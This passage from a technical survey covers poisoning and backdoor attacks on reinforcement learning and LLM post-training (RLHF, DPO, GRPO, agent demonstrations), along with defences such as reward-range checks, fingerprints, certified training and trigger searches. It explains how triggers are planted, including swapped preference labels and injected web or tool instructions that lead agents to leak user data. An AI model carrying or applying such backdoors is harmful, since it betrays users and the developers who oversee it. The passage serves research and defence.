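where σ is the same function as in the toy example. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that guesses which response the person chose. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The comparisons stay the same throughout, so poisoning this step is much like poisoning an image classifier.

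The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model, usually with PPO, to

maximise E[ r(p, x) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a response sampled from the current policy π, π₀ is the model at the start of this step, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀. The attacker does not control the responses or their scores at this point.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who wants a model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger word. The annotator adds the trigger to a random share of the prompts in a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and swaps their chosen and rejected responses. PPO training then uses the same prompts. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the harmless response.

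| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Planting the backdoor in the final language model took much more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model. Language models with 7 or 13 billion parameters acquired the backdoor only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the reward model is easy to corrupt, but that passing the backdoor on to the language model is surprisingly hard.

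Judging by their own figures, some of the difficulty seems to lie in the reward model. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the trigger had only reduced the reward model to chance. If the trigger completely reversed its preferences, accuracy would be about 27% (100% minus 73%). Poisoning 0.5% of the data brings accuracy only a little below 50%, and it takes 4% or 5% to bring it close to 27%. But accuracy barely changed between 4% and 5%, and only the higher rate gave the policy a backdoor, so the reward model can't be the whole explanation unless the size of its errors also matters.

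### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's probabilities in place of the scores. The policy still changes at every update, but it never generates the responses it is trained on.

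Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough for DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. The two rates are not comparable, because the 0.5% figure requires the attacker to train a copy of the model on clean comparisons and then poison the ones it ranks most confidently. When they picked comparisons at random, as in the main PPO experiments, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. They acknowledge this in their discussion. In a side-by-side test with 10% random poison, the two methods did about equally well.

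Even with selection, the 0.5% figure is generous given the results. The table shows how much a clean reward model's score drops when the trigger is present, after five passes through the data. A larger drop means more harmful responses.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
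| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

At 0.5%, selected poison had a far larger effect than random poison at the same rate, but a smaller effect than random poison at 4%, about half as large on two of the models. At 1%, selected poison roughly matched or exceeded the effect of random poison at 4%. Selection therefore cut the amount of poison needed by a factor of about four.

The attacker selects the comparisons once, using a model that has finished training, and the selection still works on a model that is being trained. This is probably because it predicts how strongly each comparison will change the parameters. DPO weights each comparison by σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the policy already prefers the labelled winner. At the start, every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. If clean training then teaches the policy to prefer the harmless response by a margin of 3, a comparison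 with swapped labels has m = −3 and a weight of 0.95. The selected comparisons are the ones the model would otherwise have learned best, so they change the parameters most when their labels are swapped. However, the selection depends on the model, and Llama 2's most influential comparisons had almost no overlap with those of the other two models.

### Whether a changing policy dilutes the poison

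Later work did find a gap between DPO and PPO with random poison. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses before either kind of preference training, and Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the two stages separately and together. When they poisoned only the comparisons, the attack on DPO had a success rate of 92.8% at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and 100% at 2%, but the attack on PPO had almost no effect even at 5%. The effect of poisoned fine-tuning examples did not last through clean preference training of either kind. But when the attacker poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model, PPO produced a strong backdoor in the larger models.

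The PPO result is weaker evidence because it is unclear which model it describes. According to the figure's caption, the test of reward-model poison alone used the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Sanderson and colleagues say elsewhere that this model resisted the two poisons combined, yet the figure shows the combination largely succeeding.

If the result holds, it also changes how to interpret Rando and Tramèr's earlier experiment, because they had trained their starting model on the poisoned data as well. They say that the attack works without this step, but they found the 5% threshold with both stages poisoned.

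Updates on clean prompts might undo what the policy learned from triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr's results on this are mixed. At a poisoning rate of 3%, one pass of PPO failed to install the backdoor, but two passes succeeded. Yet two passes at 3% gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though they included more triggered prompts in total. They infer that the share of triggered prompts matters more than the number. But the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, so the policy was learning from a weaker signal.

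Lack of exploration explains more. PPO can reinforce a harmful response only after the policy has written one, which was also the obstacle in the toy example. Suppose a model that has learned to refuse complies once in 1,000 attempts. If 2,125 prompts (5% of 42,500) contain the trigger and the model answers each once, a full pass would produce about two harmful responses for the reward model to reward. DPO would show the policy a harmful response to each of the 2,125 prompts. Poisoned fine-tuning examples would close this gap by teaching the model to comply under the trigger before PPO begins, which fits the finding that the two poisons work together.

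The KL term could also help a backdoor survive training, because it keeps the policy close to the starting model. If the starting model is clean, the same constraint limits how much poisoned data can change it. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison when β, which sets the strength of this constraint, was small.

An experimenter could separate these causes by keeping the poisoned reward model and triggered prompts fixed, varying the number of clean prompts, and repeating the runs from starting models that comply at different rates. If dilution is the cause, more clean prompts should weaken the backdoor whatever the starting model. If exploration is the obstacle, the starting model should matter much more.

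### Rewards from an automatic checker

For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. Training of this kind often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each one's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

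If two of eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, each of those two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A poisoned prompt is therefore useful to the attacker only while the current policy does what the attacker wants in some responses but not all.

Sanderson and colleagues correctly call GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preferences, since it uses no preference data, but an attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems and left the checker untouched. On those prompts, the ordinary reward favours harmful responses over refusals. The table shows how often models trained on mathematics gave harmful responses when the trigger was present.

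| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training with 200 poisoned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Poisoned models were about as accurate on ordinary problems as cleanly trained ones. The abstract reports a 73% average loss of safety, which is hard to match to the detailed results. Across all five models and three kinds of task, the rate of harmful responses rose by 55 percentage points, from 14% to 69%. A small part of the effect is ordinary evasion, which doesn't require poisoning. On one benchmark, the trigger raised an unpoisoned model's rate from 2% to 18%, while the poisoned model reached 59%.

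The attacker chose the prompts in advance, using Llama 3 models as stand-ins, and never observed the victim, so the choice of prompts did not adapt to the policy. But GRPO compares responses generated by the current policy, so the prompts' effect on the policy changes as it learns, much as the incentive from a malicious simulator does in a control task.

These experiments also show that a changing policy doesn't necessarily dilute poison. On the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave a success rate of 73.5%, and adding 8,000 clean mathematics problems left it at 74.4%. In further tests, success depended on the number of poisoned prompts and hardly at all on the size of the clean dataset. The mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so learning to solve them doesn't train the model to unlearn the backdoor. In RLHF for harmlessness, the clean prompts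 train the model to refuse, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Clean data therefore seem to weaken a backdoor more when they train the model against the behavior the attacker wants.

Guo and colleagues also compared training methods. Fine-tuning on example responses needed only about 50 poisoned samples to produce a backdoor as strong as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards did with 200. RLHF produced the weakest backdoors. The trigger in their own attack is a long set of instructions, which is easier to spot than a single word.

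Checkers also make mistakes without any attacker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the chance of a checker accepting a wrong answer changes as the policy changes during training, because the policy determines which wrong answers the checker sees. Studies disagree about the consequences. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), Plesner and colleagues found that error rates of up to 20% lowered a model's accuracy by less than one point, whereas Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning amplified cheating that began with a very small amount of contaminated data. An attacker would want the second kind of error, which the policy can learn to exploit.

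### Other people's responses

Some projects spread GRPO over many computers, whose owners generate responses, share them, and train on the pooled text. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied a dishonest participant who supplies a quarter of the responses and cannot alter anybody else's rewards or parameters. The attack works because GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage, so if a response reaches the right answer, training also reinforces any unwanted text in it.

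The main tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and a check with 3 billion also succeeded. The attack used no trigger, so it aimed to change the honest participants' ordinary behaviour. Within 40 rounds, nearly all their responses contained an irrelevant phrase that the attacker had planted. A false piece of arithmetic appeared in about 90%, and an unsafe software import in just over 50%. Another version of the attack more than doubled the length of responses.

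Only the attack that lengthens responses clearly adapted to the model being trained. The attacker repeatedly sampled that model and submitted its longest high-scoring responses. Most of the other poison came from prepared or edited solutions. The poison's share of all responses mattered less than its share of the responses to each prompt. The attack still worked with few dishonest participants if the attacker wrote every response to a prompt, but it failed at very low shares of poison if honest and dishonest participants answered the same prompt.

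### Agents that learn from tools and websites

Agents that use tools read web pages and program outputs that strangers may control. Developers often train these agents on recordings of a stronger agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the environment where the stronger agent was collecting data. The stronger agent followed some of the instructions, and the student agent learned the behaviour from the recordings. The attacker controlled a tool or a web page but not the dataset, and did not adapt the attack to the student's policy.

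In a customer-service test with a 7-billion-parameter student, 200 of 4,000 recordings were poisoned, and the student leaked user data in 100% of triggered tasks. On a set of web tasks, an 8-billion-parameter student with 2.3% of its data poisoned leaked user data in 92% of triggered tasks. The trigger in both tests was the planted instruction itself, which students without this training already obeyed in 17% of customer-service cases and 41% of web cases.

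When Boisvert and colleagues edited the recordings directly in the customer-service test, the backdoor never worked with 40 bad examples, but its success rate jumped from 1% with 80 to 97% with 100. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on a model with 32 billion parameters. On the web tasks, a trigger of natural-looking text worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random string of the same length. But Rando and Tramèr, who used much shorter triggers, found that all seven corrupted the reward model about equally well.

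All this poisoning took place during supervised learning. Boisvert and colleagues then trained a poisoned 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, and the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so it did not discourage the hidden behaviour.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in coding agents. The attacker publishes a backdoored model but has no access to the developer's later training. Supervised training on clean examples cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then changed the rate by at most one percentage point in the main test. In another test of the 30-billion-parameter model,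 the rate rose from 6% to 12%, but the test had only 100 cases, so the rise could be due to chance.

Zhan and colleagues then tried an idea close to BadRL's, preparing the backdoor so that ordinary training would reinforce it. If g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c the gradient of the clean loss, one clean update with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

−η (g_b · g_c)

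A positive product means that clean training strengthens the backdoor. Unlike BadRL's mutual information, this measure accounts for direction. The researchers adjusted the published model to make the product positive and the backdoor stronger. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the backdoor's success rate after supervised training from 20% to 74%, and the rate after GRPO was 76%. Because the adjustment changed both the product and the backdoor's strength, these figures do not show how much each contributed, although separate tests linked each to the backdoor's survival. Before this adjustment, planting the backdoor cut the number of tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that could reveal the attack.

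The attacker estimated both gradients before release, anticipating the developer's training without tracking it as it happened. The analysis covers supervised updates and does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

### What carries over from control tasks

The table compares the main ideas from games and simulated robots with the language-model studies above.

| Idea from control tasks | Closest test on language models |
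|---|---|
| Rewards can plant a trigger | Tested by Rando and Tramèr through a reward model and by Guo and colleagues through a checker |
| Ordinary training can be made to reinforce a backdoor (BadRL) | Zhan and colleagues tested this for supervised training, with a fixed trigger |
| The learner can mistake the attacker's action for its own (Q-Incept) | Blagoev and colleagues tested something similar, without a trigger |
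| An attacker gains by watching the learner | Blagoev and colleagues sampled the current model in one attack; no test used its value estimates |
| False rewards should track the policy's current value (SleeperNets) | None |
| A trigger tuned on a frozen policy may fail, or need a delay (BadRL, TooBadRL) | None during reinforcement learning |
| A malicious simulator can plant a backdoor during live training (Daze) | None; Boisvert and colleagues poisoned recorded demonstrations |

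The closest work on tuned triggers is P-Trojan, a 2026 attack whose authors include Cui and Han, who also worked on BadRL. According to Zhan and colleagues, P-Trojan adjusts the words of the trigger so that the trigger's gradients align with those of clean tasks, but it plants the backdoor through supervised training.

SleeperNets' correction would have little effect on a model that writes one response and receives one score, because there is no later reward to subtract. It could matter for agents that take dozens of steps with tools, where an early action that serves the attacker may make the agent lose the reward for finishing the task.

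## Protecting the training run

The attacks on control tasks need some combination of access to the training records or rewards, knowledge of what the agent has learned so far, and time for the backdoor to form. A developer can try to deny the attacker each of these during training, but few researchers have tested defences at this stage. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) both describe defences that act once the finished agent is running.

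### Checking and limiting rewards

The easiest check to run compares every reward with the lowest and highest values the task can produce. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* describes this check and notes that it gives no false alarms, because unpoisoned rewards always fall within the range. It would catch the outsized rewards that SleeperNets and *TrojDRL* inserted into Q\*bert.

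Clipping moves an out-of-range reward to the nearest limit without reporting it. This can weaken an attack, but it also removes the evidence, so a developer who clips rewards should also log each time it happens.

When the researchers kept false rewards within the range, raising the poisoning rate sometimes made the older attacks less effective. On Frogger, an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% lowered SleeperNets' success from 46% to 0% and TrojDRL's from 44% to 4%. Success on Pacman also fell. A plausible reason is that extra triggered steps give the agent more chances to learn that the target action does more harm than a capped bonus can offset. On Breakout, both attacks still worked almost every time, so reward limits protect some tasks far better than others.

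Range checks on rewards do not stop Q-Incept, which keeps its rewards within the range and relabels successful actions as the target action. Its records falsely link the target action to results that other actions produced. A stricter check would recompute each reward from the recorded state and action. It might catch a top reward in a state where scoring was impossible, but this is an inference, and the check would not work where people supply the rewards. It is also safer to take the range from the task definition than to estimate it from the data, because an attacker who tampers from the first episode could widen the estimated range.

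### Checking records, simulators and code

SleeperNets and Q-Incept rewrite episodes after they finish. A developer could detect such edits with cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if any part of the data changes. The software would compute a fingerprint for each step as it happens and store it where the training process cannot write. Just before the update, it would check the recorded step against that fingerprint. This defence is an untested inference from how the attacks work, and it would miss any tampering before the software makes the fingerprint.

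In the Daze attack, the simulator sends false states from the start. A developer could check for this by replaying the same actions from the same starting point in a trusted copy of the simulator that did not come from the attacker. Daze repeats some states and swaps some of the agent's actions for random ones, so the outputs of the two simulators should soon diverge. This check is an inference from how the attack works.

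The code that handles the records can also be malicious. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes TrojanentRL, an attack that replaces the rollout buffer, the component that holds each batch of experience until the next update. The replacement adds a small white trigger to the corner of some images and changes the rewards to favour the target action.

Clean data alone cannot stop this attack, because the buffer poisons clean experience before the agent learns from it. A developer who discovers the backdoor could delete the weights, install a trusted copy of the game and train a new agent from scratch, but the new agent would learn the backdoor as well. Fine-tuning the old agent on clean experience fails for the same reason. Vyas and colleagues argue this from the attack's design and did not run a retraining experiment. Their argument assumes that the developer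 keeps using the same buffer, so replacing it would end the attack.

In tests on six Atari games at poisoning rates of 0.020% to 0.025%, TrojanentRL succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% of the time on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. On those three games, the trigger still cut the agent's return by 41% to 78%.

Vyas and colleagues describe these results as comparable to or better than *TrojDRL*'s. But the benign returns they list for *TrojDRL* match Cui and colleagues' figures, to within rounding, on all four games the papers share. Cui and colleagues used about a tenth of the poisoning rate. If the figures come from that paper, the comparison is unfair to *TrojDRL*, which succeeded at least 99% of the time in its original tests at a poisoning rate of 0.025%.

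Attackers have already used this route against machine-learning software. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package that exploited the order in which an installer searches for software. They call on developers to verify the integrity of each component and track where each model came from, but they did not test these measures. A matching fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since somebody approved it, which helps only if the approved version was not already malicious.

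A buffer is also easy to test directly, because it should return records unchanged. If a malicious buffer altered 0.025% of records at random, a test with 20,000 records would contain about five altered ones. This is again an inference, and malicious code might detect the test and leave the records unaltered.

InfrectroRL, the other attack in the paper, edits the finished weights instead of interfering with training. The attacker takes a trained agent, changes some of its weights so that one neuron in each layer responds only to the trigger, and uploads the result under a name similar to the original's. This requires no training data and only minutes of computation. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on all six games and cut returns by 73% to 100% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the agent's returns stayed between 85% and 100% of a clean agent's. A developer could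 publish a fingerprint of the weights when training ends, so that anyone who downloads them can check for changes.

The table shows which checks should work against each attack, judging by the published designs.

| Attack | Reward-range check | Records against a separate log | Simulator against a trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Catches large false rewards | Should work | No |
| Q-Incept | No | Should work | No |
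| Daze | No | No | Should work |
| TrojanentRL | Depends on the false rewards | Should work if the log is outside the buffer | No |
| InfrectroRL | No | No | No |

### Working out what the true rewards could have been

If the attacker controls the rewards at their source, there may be no untampered record for comparison, but the learner can still allow for tampering. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that lets the target policy beat every other policy by a margin m. A larger gap would require a larger change, so such an attacker leaves some alternative actions exactly m behind, and the defender should suspect those actions.

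Take a task with one state and two actions, as an illustration. Action A truly pays 1 and action B pays 0, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B with m = 0.1. The smallest sufficient change makes A pay 0.45 and B pay 0.55. A defender who sees a gap of exactly 0.1 can reason that the true rewards were

A: 0.45 + x

B: 0.55 − x

for some x of at least 0. B could therefore pay far less than it appears to, while A pays at least 0.45. Tossing a coin between them earns 0.5 on average whatever x is, so it is the best choice in the worst case. The undefended agent would choose B and earn nothing.

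In larger tasks, the defender looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over all the reward functions that could have led to the poisoned one. Banihashem and colleagues prove that

return of the defence policy under the true rewards ≥ its return under the poisoned rewards

The defender can therefore calculate a safe minimum without knowing the true rewards. On a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 per step under the true rewards, the defence policy 0.03 and the attacker's policy −0.42. The figure's caption appears to swap the attacker's two scores, but only −0.42 fits the statement that the defence improved on the attack.

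The guarantee assumes that the learner has the full table of poisoned rewards and knows the transition probabilities, so it does not cover an agent that learns by trial and error. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't react to the defence. The defender has to set an upper limit on m, and the defence gives no protection if the attacker uses a larger margin. In the example, suppose the defender allows for margins up to 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3. The rewards become 0.35 and 0.65, and the defender takes the gap to be genuine because it is above the limit, and picks B. The attacker has to change each reward by only slightly more, 0.65 instead of 0.55. If the defender sets the limit very high, they may reject the best policy when nobody has tampered with anything.

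Random noise added after the attack also weakened the defence, because it hid which actions were exactly m behind. Errors in a neural network's value estimates would probably do the same. Most of the backdoor attacks described earlier are also not designed to keep the total reward change small, so the defender's reasoning would not apply to them.

### Learning algorithms with limited losses

Other methods limit how much total reward a learner can lose when an attacker corrupts part of its training. The usual measure is regret, the reward that the learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, prove that their algorithm's regret is at most about

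(C + 1) × [ √(SAT) + SA(C + S) ]

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of training steps and C the number of corrupted episodes. The full bound also has logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the length of an episode. If C stays fixed while training continues, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm does not need to know C. It runs several learners in parallel, and each records a smaller share of the episodes than the one before: about a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. If eight episodes are corrupted, the learner that records an eighth of them receives only one on average. This learner is slow but hard to mislead, so the algorithm uses its data to rule out poor actions for the faster learners.

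In this analysis, the attacker sees the current policy and the training history before each episode, then decides whether and how to corrupt the episode. The attacker can change rewards and transitions, but must choose the changes before the agent acts. A rule such as +1 for the target action and −1 for any other fits this model because the attacker can write it in advance. The model excludes an outer-loop attacker, who reads a finished episode before choosing which steps to edit.

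Later algorithms have better bounds. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), the best bounds add a term for corruption to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying the two, and a lower bound shows that this is about as good as possible. If the ordinary regret is 1,000 and C is 100, adding gives 1,100, whereas multiplying by C + 1 gives 101,000. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures corruption by the largest change it makes to the estimated worth of any action in any state. The paper's main analysis assumes that false rewards stay within the normal range, which in effect assumes that the range check is already in place.

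These results also depend on whether the attacker sees the agent's action before tampering. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls an attacker weak if it fixes its tampering for every action before the learner chooses, and strong if it sees the choice first. Its algorithm limits regret against a strong attacker to about √(dT log K) + dC, where d is the number of features that describe an action, K is the number of actions and C is now the attacker's total budget for changing rewards. No algorithm can avoid the dC term. The result covers only repeated choices in which actions do not lead to new states, and the learner must know C.

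These guarantees offer little protection against a backdoor. Regret measures performance on the ordinary task, where a backdoored agent does well, so an agent can have low regret and still respond to a trigger. A small poisoning rate can also corrupt many episodes. If an attacker alters 0.025% of steps at random and episodes last 1,000 steps, about 22% of episodes contain at least one altered step. The number of corrupted episodes, C, then grows in proportion to the length of training, so the bounds no longer guarantee that the average loss per step shrinks.

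*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) presents an algorithm that protects Q-learning from false rewards of any size. For every state and action, the algorithm keeps all the rewards received. It uses half of them to set cut-off points, then averages those in the other half that lie between the cut-offs. If the average is still implausibly large, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The limit for this check tightens as data accumulate.

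If each reward is false with probability β, the error in the Q-values after T steps is at most of order 1/√T + √β, ignoring factors that depend on the task. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. Maity and Mitra prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an error of order σ√β/(1 − γ), where σ is the spread of the honest rewards. At β = 0.025% and γ = 0.99, √β is 0.016, but dividing by 1 − γ makes the error of order 1.6σ. If the honest rewards have no random variation, the lower bound is zero, and the learner can recover the exact reward for each state and action by taking the median, as long as more than half the records for that pair are honest.

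This attacker can use the history of training to choose false rewards, but the steps it corrupts are picked at random. It cannot alter states or actions. The learner collects its data with a fixed policy that tries every action in every state, so false rewards don't affect which states it visits next. Backdoor attacks break these assumptions. In particular, a state containing the trigger may occur only through tampering, so all of its rewards can be false, in which case there are no true rewards for a trimmed average or a median to recover.

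### Certified training on fixed data

A certified defence calculates a limit on the damage that a given amount of poison can do to a particular trained policy. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) do this by adding random noise to every update. They set the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. They repeat the training 50 times and combine the resulting policies.

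Suppose returns lie between 0 and b, and training on the clean data gives an average return of J. If an attacker alters up to r records, the average return is still at least

e^(−p) (J − bq)

where p and q are the privacy losses for r records. More noise makes them smaller, and altering more records makes them larger. A second certificate covers individual states. If enough of the 50 policies agree on an action, altering r records cannot change the combined choice. Both certificates hold with a confidence of 99.9%.

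The noise makes the agent play worse. On Breakout, the average return of a deep Q-network fell from 385 without noise to 367, 321 and 268 at three increasing noise levels. The defense guaranteed that the agent would keep at least half its return with up to 7.17% of episodes altered on Freeway and 2.05% on Breakout. The paper gives 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA, an earlier certified method. But one episode is 0.1% of the 976 in the Freeway dataset, so the COPA figures must come from a larger dataset or contain a misplaced decimal point. COPA also certifies particular runs of the game, not the average return.

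The certificate for individual states is more relevant to backdoors because a developer could in principle compute it for any state the agent encounters, including one with a trigger. On Breakout, though, it tolerated an average of only 18 altered steps out of two million at the highest noise level, while poisoning at *TrojDRL*'s rate would alter 500.

The certificates hold for any changes the attacker makes to at most r records. But the dataset is complete before learning starts, so the attacker cannot react to the learner's updates. An agent that learns online would need a different proof, because one altered step can change the policy and therefore all the data the agent collects afterwards.

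### Hiding the learner's parameters

Keeping the learner's Q-table secret might slow down an attacker who relies on reading it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, attacks that read the table could avoid the exponential wait that non-adaptive attacks faced. However, they did not test secrecy as a defence, and non-adaptive attacks still succeeded eventually.

Judging from the attacks' designs, restricting access to the policy should hinder some backdoor attacks more than others. It should hinder TooBadRL, which needs the policy network to tune its trigger, and UNIDOOR, which needs to show the trigger to the live agent. It would leave the core of SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze intact, because SleeperNets estimates values from recorded rewards, Q-Incept trains its own network, and Daze uses no information about the learner. An attacker who can rewrite the training records may also be able to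 read the parameters, in which case the developer would first have to secure the machine.

### Whether backdoors fade during clean training

If the attacker loses access partway through, the rest of the training is clean, but experiments disagree about whether clean training removes the backdoor. The offline backdoors that Gong and colleagues planted barely weakened during clean training a tenth as long as the original run. *BACKDOORL* reports that 500 further rounds of fine-tuning changed the victim's winning rate by no more than about one percentage point. It suggests that the agent doesn't unlearn its response because the trigger seldom appears in normal play.

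Other backdoors faded more, including the one planted in Surround by opponents that lose on purpose. *TrojDRL*'s backdoor was absent at the end of training on Breakout when the attacker put all the poison at the beginning. It may have faded, or the agent may never have learned it.

In Zhan and colleagues' tests on coding agents, supervised training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. Extra supervised training on the same examples weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. A developer therefore cannot assume that ending with a long period of clean training will remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning a finished policy to repair it raises the same problem.

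Developers could also test saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, from several points in the run. None of these studies tried this as a defence, but some of their results suggest that it could help. Zhan and colleagues found that the backdoor's success rate rose and fell during supervised training, so a single test might come at a low point and miss it. But testing directly for the backdoor requires a guess at the trigger, and developers usually don't have one.

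Poisoning may still affect ordinary performance enough to be noticed. Early poisoning held back the hopping robot in *TooBadRL*, and the malicious opponents in Surround made training episodes noticeably longer. A developer would need a trusted run for comparison, since clean runs also differ from one another. Saved copies of the policy would also let the developer restore one from before the tampering, if the logs show when it began.

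## Testing and repairing a policy after training

A defender who examines a finished policy works with fixed parameters that already contain any backdoor, so a pattern that triggers bad behaviour in one test will still trigger it later. By contrast, an attacker who tunes a trigger on a frozen policy runs the risk that further training will change the weights the trigger exploits.

After training, the defender can use the attacker's cross-entropy trigger loss to search for a trigger while holding the policy's parameters θ fixed, because θ already includes the effect of any poison. This search is difficult because the defender usually knows neither the target action nor what the trigger looks like, and small patterns can also fool a policy that has no backdoor.

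### Looking for a suspiciously small patch

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues designed for image classifiers in 2019, looks for an output that is unusually easy to produce. To use it on a policy, the defender treats every action as a class. The defender needs the network's weights and a set of clean states, and solves this problem for each action a:

minimise E[ −log π(a | (1 − m)·s + m·Δ) ] + λ × (size of m)

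The mask m and the pattern Δ describe a patch as in *TrojDRL*, and λ controls how heavily the search penalizes large patches. The search produces one patch per action. If one patch is much smaller than the others, it may be a trigger.

The defender scores each patch by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. Suppose the patches for six actions cover 60, 55, 58, 62, 57 and 9 pixels. The median size is 57.5 and the median distance is 2.5, so the nine-pixel patch scores 48.5 / 3.7, or about 13, while none of the others scores above 1.3.

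The comparison works less well for policies than for classifiers with many classes. CartPole has only two actions, and two patch sizes are always equally far from their median, so neither can be an outlier. Continuous actions do not form classes. A policy without a backdoor may also choose one action much more often than the others. If a Breakout agent stays still in most states, a tiny patch might be enough to make it stay still in the rest, and the test would raise a false alarm.

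The harm also takes longer to appear than in an image classifier, where each misclassified image is already a mistake. One wrong move in a game may do no harm, and the trigger may appear many times before a backdoored agent loses a life, as in *TrojDRL*'s Breakout tests. A defender who checks single actions therefore can't tell which of them matter.

Neural Cleanse has also worked poorly for repairing policies. In *Plan2Cleanse*'s tests on Breakout, the repair lowered a backdoored agent's score from 22.9 to 8.2 without the trigger, and from 16.3 to 6.5 with it.

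### Filtering what the policy sees

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, do not search for the trigger. They filter every observation before it reaches the policy. The defender doesn't need the weights, only some states from an environment that the attacker cannot touch. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the covariance of the clean states and find the directions in which they vary most.
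2. Put those directions into the columns of a matrix E.
3. Replace each new observation s with E Eᵀ s, which keeps the part of s along those directions and discards the rest.

In the toy example with two weights, clean inputs always had a zero in the second position, so the filter would turn the triggered input (−1, 2) back into (−1, 0), removing the trigger (0, 2). But the trigger (2, 0), which turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), would get through because the filter would leave (1, 0) unchanged.

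Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy comes within ε of the best possible return, even when the trigger is present, if the number of clean interactions is of order

D / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

where D is the number of values in a state. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to controllers for mobile phone networks, lists two further conditions. The policy's output must not change too abruptly with its input, and triggered states must stay within a finite size on average.

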